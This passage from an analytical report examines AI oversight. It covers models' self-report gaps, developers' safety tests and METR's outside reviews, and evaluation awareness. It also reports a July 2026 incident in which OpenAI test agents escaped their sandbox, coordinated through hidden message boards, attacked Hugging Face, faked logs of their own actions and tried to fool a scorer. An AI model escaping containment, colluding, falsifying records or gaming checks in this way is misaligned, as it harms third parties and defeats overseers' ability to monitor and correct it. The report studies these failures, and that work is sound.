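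Whether models can predict their own behaviour matters more for oversight. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in various situations, compared the answers with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Models also understated how often they behaved harmfully, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 on one test. Asking what AI assistants in general would do raised the correlation to 0.16, and asking models to choose between two situations raised it to 0.22. The models could apparently predict something about how assistants behave in general, but little about how their own behaviour differed from that of other assistants.

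*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports similar results from a questionnaire on five traits that appear in models' behaviour. The models' answers were consistent, but for four of the traits they predicted neither objective measures of behaviour nor how people saw the model. Wordiness was a partial exception. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions agreed more with model judges' ratings than with people's, so a developer who used a model to validate these self-reports could be falsely reassured. The models may also have answered the survey in a manner particular to surveys, which would make the gap between self-report and behaviour look larger.

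Models in these studies mostly had to give general descriptions, whereas a confession is about a specific answer that is still in the conversation. Confessing is easier, which probably explains much of why OpenAI's results look so much better.

Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. For four such traits, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Confessions therefore need checking, and developers can't interpret them without knowing the model's false-confession rate.

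### Training models to reveal hidden behaviour

Some researchers try to improve models' self-reports by training on cases where the researchers know the truth. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models on 770 short exchanges in which the model answers a factual question, correctly or not, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. The aim is that a model that learns to admit simple errors will also admit to hidden objectives.

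*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses planted behaviours instead. The researchers trained many versions of a model, each with a known quirk, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each version describe its quirk. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on versions not used in its training.

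That skill appears to be limited. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the adapter on seven planted behaviours. It detected some but consistently reported wrong behaviours in place of the others. Their own adapter, which they train separately for each model on the data that gave the model its behaviour, detected all seven and made up behaviours about half as often.

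This is a promising way to find out what a model has learned from a particular set of data, and a developer has both the model and the data that the method requires. But researchers had planted the behaviours in these tests, so they could tell a correct report from an invented one. If a model had picked up a behaviour by accident, the developer would need other evidence to know whether the report was true.

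## How do developers' own safety tests hold up when outsiders check them?

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. The developer also writes the public account of those tests. Since 2025, a few companies have let outsiders see more of the evidence behind these accounts, so readers can now compare a company's reasoning with an outsider's view of it.

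### From test results to a published judgment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains how the company reaches its decision. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide how much the model could help someone build a weapon. Besides automated tests, Anthropic uses red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance. It then compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks.

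Anthropic publishes a system card with each model. It also publishes less frequent risk reports, which cover all its models and in which it argues how dangerous they are with existing safeguards. Each new system card explains whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. Outside evaluators contribute to this work, but Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the September 2026 card.

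Developers have a lot of discretion over safety testing, including which tests to run. For example, Anthropic may skip expensive methods such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance what AI can do.

A developer also decides how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and the developer will add safeguards if the success rate in testing reaches 50%. The model stays far below that threshold if each test allows one attempt, but its success rate rises to 65% if each test allows ten independent attempts and requires only one success.

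Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks in a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, partly because few people would pay for such a set-up.

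Even when a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to interpret the result. In a test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured their effect on simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a developer that can decide whether a test counts is not bound by the test's threshold.

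Finally, the developer chooses what to publish. Anthropic has chosen to disclose some bad news. In an August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the report's most serious disclosure was an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

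### METR's reviews of three risk assessments

METR had reviewed three earlier risk assessments by Anthropic. Two covered sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third covered models that could automate scientific research and dangerously speed it up.

| Review and models | What METR saw | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict |
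|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers and one staff interview | Very low but not negligible risk | Agreed, but found some of the reasoning about hidden goals possibly overconfident |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible risk | Agreed, but was uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals from the tests |
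| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Non-public supplement, including the questions from a staff survey | Very low risk | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

In the first report, Anthropic (2025) relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning when it attempted them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the others. Its main objection was that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model never to write about such a goal, so reading its reasoning would not reveal it. The model might also learn to recognise tests without saying so in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4 and did not change its conclusion.

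METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions, as happened in OpenAI's experiment on cheating at programming tasks. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

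Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 relied more heavily on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and monitoring meant to reveal dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questions whether this assessment was sensitive enough. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. It also knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and an assessment that misses mild misbehaviour may also miss something worse. The milder misbehaviour included cheating. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because METR used different software and cheating-detection methods for the two models.

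Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems with its own test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret side task without attracting attention. The published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### The survey of 16 employees

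Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three people thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

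METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with Anthropic's follow-up. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but one of the five people never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

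The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have produced the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero. The survey's title and introduction also presented it as a way to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR suspected that this wording encouraged lower estimates. Its own research had also found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

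The sample was small too. If one in ten of the company's researchers had seen the model do an entry-level researcher's work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research enormously before fully automating it. For instance, models might run all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. The danger could therefore remain even if a developer ruled out full automation.

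METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research. That is a sensible basis for a verdict in May, but Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore suggests that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it does not show that the company had good enough evidence at the time.

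Anthropic's revisions in response to METR improved its reports but also hide how many problems the first drafts had. In the 2025 review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three between versions. A revision of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report resolved two more significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of that report and recommends its review of the original. METR (2026) also recommends its review of the original report on automated research, for which it prepared a second review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result.

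### What a dishonest developer could hide

When METR published its first review, it said its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. The claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic advance was supported by the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models, which METR could not verify. METR had hoped to interview several employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

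Anthropic could also check METR's reviews for confidential information, and in 2026 it had a general right to veto them. It used neither power to change METR's conclusions. METR did rephrase one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. For future reviews, METR wants Anthropic to have only the right to make redactions.

The first review was also an easy test of the arrangement, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4 and its policy did not yet require such a report for a model of that ability. A developer would have much more reason to mislead a reviewer if an unfavourable review could delay an important release.

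Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group, also reviewed the 2025 report. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's writers explains that the team had the same information as the writers, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many results. The team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that both reviews endorsed the risk estimate but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. The writers largely agreed with the criticism, though they did not accept every point and thought more discussion could have settled some of the disputes.

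Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the misunderstanding about training pressure became clear only in response to METR's questions, even though the internal team had better access than METR. People inside a company may take for granted something that an outsider asks them to confirm in writing. But this is only one case, and METR had read a draft of the internal review, so it could concentrate on questions the team had left open.

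### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the test conversations, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 3.3%, underestimating the true rate by about a third.

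In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic investigate how common evaluation awareness was in its alignment assessment and how it affected the results. Anthropic has since published measurements of how common it is. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and had a judge score each one. In 43% of them, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic hardly estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can tell that the results are less reliable but not whether they are too favourable.

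### When the model helps to build the test

A model can also affect its results by working on the tests. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software that tested it. A misaligned model could alter the tests to hide its abilities or goals. There was no evidence that Opus 4.6 had done so, but developers increasingly rely on coding agents, and the best available agent is often the model they are about to test.

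An honest model could distort the results too. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A faulty grading program marks 10 of the right answers as wrong and 10 of the wrong answers as right, so the score is still 60. Someone then asks the model to investigate its failures. It finds the 10 right answers marked wrong and corrects the grading, but nobody checks the answers that passed. Every correction is justified, yet the score rises to 70 when the model answered only 60 questions correctly.

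Human engineers can make the same mistake, but a model that checks the grading of its own answers may also repeat its misunderstandings, as may an agent that writes the tests for its own bug fixes. How much this matters depends on the test. An inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities may only make the developer too cautious, but an inflated score on a test of honesty could lead the developer to release a model it should have held back.

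Developers can reduce these risks by recording every change to a test, having people or an unrelated model review the changes, and checking passed answers as carefully as failed ones. In its March review, METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews, such as scanning training tasks for incentives to seek power, and to have people check the models' judgments. It also suggested keeping some alignment tests entirely separate from the work of improving the model, so that the company could not tune the model to pass them.

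Models have since taken on more of this work. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Claude may notice errors or gaps, but it is also the subject of the assessment, so its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound.

### Tests by a rival

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misalignment. Each used its own internal tests, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini raised more concerns than comparable Claude models, especially about their willingness to help with harmful requests.

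A rival developer has the expertise to run difficult tests and no reason to flatter the other company's model. It may have a reason to make that model look bad, but Anthropic published a comparison in which its own model did worse, which makes the findings more credible. Exchanging tests also helps because a developer may have improved its models against its own tests until those tests no longer reveal much. The rival's models have not been improved against the same tests, so differences between the two companies' models on one company's tests need careful interpretation.

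The exchange between the two AI companies resembles the nuclear industry's peer inspections, but those are regular and cover every US operator, whereas the companies described theirs as a pilot.

### What outsiders cover and what they can see

Companies and outsiders also tend to examine different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared developers' release reports with evaluations published after release. Developers' reporting on social effects was often sparse and, in areas such as bias and environmental impact, had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But more outside testing would not fill every gap, because only developers can give authoritative information about matters such as the origin of the training data and the cost of training, and they often gave these a low priority.

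METR got unusually broad access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looks at AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their full written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The report covered agents that the companies were already using internally, whereas a system card describes a model at release.

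METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

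The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any of them could have withdrawn without METR saying so, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator that needs future access can therefore end up reporting less, whoever pays for the work.

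METR's assessments of new Claude models before release have been more limited. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough harder tasks ready. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own testing with answers from Anthropic.

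Anthropic could edit METR's summaries for the two later models, although METR approved the final text. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says METR's findings are consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research is low. This agreement would support Anthropic's view more strongly if less of METR's evidence had come from Anthropic. METR (2026) also reports gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

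Companies later took some of the steps recommended in these reviews. In March 2026, METR urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, but this followed problems in its security tests and may not have been a response to METR.

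### Failures that appeared only in use

Tests can also miss a problem because real work differs from the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in several ways when staff began using it. OpenAI's tests before this internal release had not revealed these kinds of misbehaviour, and the company paused access to the model after seeing them.

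In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on a public website, getting past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

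Earlier models usually gave up when they met such restrictions, so tests of short tasks had shown little sign of this behaviour. A long task gives a model more chances to find a way around an obstacle, and steps that each seem acceptable can add up to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI responded by building new tests from the incidents, training the model to remember instructions for longer, and adding a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

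OpenAI then put the model back into a few situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In the several weeks after it restored limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since OpenAI chose the situations and rated the severity itself, and it could not guarantee that the model would misbehave in the same way again.

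New tests based on past incidents are most useful against similar failures. OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and it now combines testing with limited release and close monitoring. This makes the quality of that monitoring more important, but OpenAI's monitoring was incomplete that same month in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

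## What did OpenAI's monitoring miss in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents used an internal store of software packages to leave each other notes. Some reached the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data.

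Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI did not find evidence until July 20 that its own agents were involved, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's own report on the incident, published on August 26. The last column is a judgment based on that account, using the three steps of detection, reporting and action.

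| Date | Warning | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July | Reporting |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Action, then reporting |
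| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that the package store had been compromised at administrator level | Staff rebuilt the store and fixed the known weakness, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 | Reporting and action |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | None | Detection |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Detection |
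| July 19–20 | A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and linked the two incidents within about a day | Nothing, but it was late |

OpenAI therefore detected part of the problem three times before the attack. Sabin (2026) likewise writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

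The first warning came during training on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own. The team noticed this two weeks later, but OpenAI gives no sign that anyone responded. The delay mattered because the research model behind most of the attack was in training during this period. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

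OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. One plausible reason is that the alert concerned a scan of the internal network, which is something agents do in hacking tests. Once responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, it had an innocent explanation. But they had also found the message board, which did not belong in the test.

Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff treated the compromise of July 5 mainly as a software weakness. They fixed it, told the software's developer and restarted the tests. The fix closed one route but did not change the agents' behaviour, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet and built another board.

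The July 19 alert led to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck, since it concerned the agents' separate activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found traces of OpenAI's package store, so the company might have connected the intrusion to OpenAI anyway.

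OpenAI may have been warned even earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The Times saw the messages, but the account of what happened afterwards comes from employees who spoke anonymously. If that account is right, executives knew about the concern and put the release schedule first.

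### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task. The evidence for the first cause is good. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

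The word "rare" is less convincing. The scale of the July attack was new, but the conditions for it had been present for two months. The agents that started the first board in May also faced tasks they could not complete because files were missing or out of reach. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident.

OpenAI had long used models to read other models' reasoning. It says these monitors missed the behaviour because it had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used and paid less attention to research work such as training and testing. The nearly complete coverage it reported in March applied only to internal coding, not to the runs in which the behaviour developed.

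OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack. The argument has three parts:

- **Filters for dangerous requests.** These would have marked the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks for hacking, so such a filter would presumably also flag agents that followed the rules.
- **Product instructions.** In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product reduced attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their previous rate. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, up to seven would have remained. That might have been too few for a group effort, but a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.
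- **Automatic review.** A second model checks risky actions before they run. When OpenAI tried it on a set of records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

These results make it likely that the same models would have done less damage inside OpenAI's products. They are weaker evidence about monitoring in general, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the incident, on behaviour it already knew about.

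OpenAI says that if its current monitor of models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and people let the test run after an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI has since given responders stricter rules on when to pause a test, which address that failure more directly than a better monitor does.

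OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company published almost none of the models' actual reasoning and none of its employees'. The employees' reasoning matters more here, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether staff in June misunderstood the danger, lacked the authority to stop the test or felt pressure to finish it. Each of these problems would need a different remedy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents are also missing.

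### An outside inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail:

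- **Time.** They worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later.
- **Questions.** They could answer seven agreed questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
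- **Redaction.** They were free to describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- **Payment.** They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to do the analysis.

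The inquiry's limits on dates and questions excluded most of what the table above covers. It did not examine the warning in May, the decision to let the test run on June 27 or the alert on July 19. It mentions the outage and the restart of testing only briefly and relies on OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The public account of how OpenAI's oversight failed therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

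METR received no fee, but it still needed to stay on good terms with AI companies, which had also affected its earlier report on four of them. Wijk and colleagues also worried that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admit that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

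### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when it began. These were separate agents with separate tasks, and they organised themselves, with some assigning work to others.

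OpenAI describes agents that went to Hugging Face to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues identified a different likely motive. According to them, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. This motive is more worrying for oversight because the agents were trying to defeat what they thought was a check on their work.

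Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that a command appeared to produce a result it had not. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. However, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI had not noticed these cases. A monitor that relies on a record the agent can alter needs another way to confirm what happened.

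The agents might also have warned someone, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part. Yet a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some thought it was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI's confession training relies on asking a model for a report, and nobody had asked these agents for one.

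Most of these findings depended on getting more data. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only 3 of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

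For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent or its script. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked parts of their records. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, it would have missed this and given readers a much poorer picture of how the agents cooperated. Tracing random messages this way is a good model for other reviews because it checks whether a company's selection is complete without relying on the company's assurance, provided the list of messages is itself complete.

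### An implicated model as investigator

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Copies of Sol searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The copies produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

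The investigators could not experiment on the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Using Sol to read the records was a separate compromise that caused three kinds of difficulty.

Copies of Sol made ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to catch these mistakes and expect that others remain.

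Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

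Finally, Sol might have misled the investigators on purpose. They saw no evidence of this but doubt they would have noticed. Other copies of Sol had knowingly joined in forbidden activity, and reading about agents that helped each other might encourage a model to do the same.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure for the message board's size comes largely from text searches that anyone with the data could repeat. The count of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classifications, but an attack leaves concrete traces that a person can check. Sol's leniency could most distort the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automatic checks, because Sol had to judge motives, and a model that accepts an agent's excuses will find fewer bad ones. Having another developer's model search the same transcripts for deception would have been a useful test, even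 though models from different companies share many errors.

Wijk and colleagues say that careful human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but that the inquiry could not have been done in six days without AI. The choice of model therefore mattered less than the lack of people and time that made them rely on it so heavily.

### A narrow inquiry or a good precedent

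In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but consider the arrangement plainly inadequate. The company whose models had escaped chose the investigators, decided what they saw and would decide what to do about the findings. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits on the investigation, but they object to OpenAI setting them.

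METR's own standards lend this criticism some support. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigations of such incidents to cover which safeguards were active at the time, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI's terms excluded the last two questions, as well as any assessment of how well the safeguards worked.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them visit while its own investigation was still under way, made nine researchers available to answer questions, and provided more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, including the models' raw reasoning. When they reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

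The precedent is good for access to evidence about models but poor for investigating a developer's own conduct, which requires access to the people who received the warnings and freedom to ask what they did next. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra as saying that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to bring in investigators or share data.

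## Can a developer build independent checks inside the company?

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue, although responders had found a message board that did not belong in it. A company can try to prevent such failures by separating the people who check its models from those who build and sell them. The company still pays both groups, but it can choose who appoints the checkers, what they can see and whether they can stop anything. The table describes how four such arrangements usually work, though companies vary.

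| Check | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team outside the product line | Senior executives | The company, from a budget executives set | Models, tests and training records | Often nothing, because it only recommends |
| Internal audit | The board, or executives with its approval | The company, ideally from a budget the board approves | In principle, everything | Nothing directly |
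| Board committee | The board | The company | Mostly what managers and auditors bring to it | A release, if it has that power |
| Protected reporting channel | The company, sometimes because the law requires it | The company | Whatever staff choose to report | Nothing until someone acts |

A safety team mainly finds faults. A reporting channel can get reports of them past a manager who doesn't want to hear them, and a board committee can act on them. Internal audit checks whether the rest of the system works. A company with only one of these can easily fail at another step, as Boeing did when its engineers' concerns about MCAS never reached the regulator.

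### What an internal audit would examine

Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that a chief audit executive lead internal audit. This person would identify the company's main risks and propose an audit plan for the board to approve. The audits could examine the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions.

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
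|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful output | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights | Moderately | Medium |
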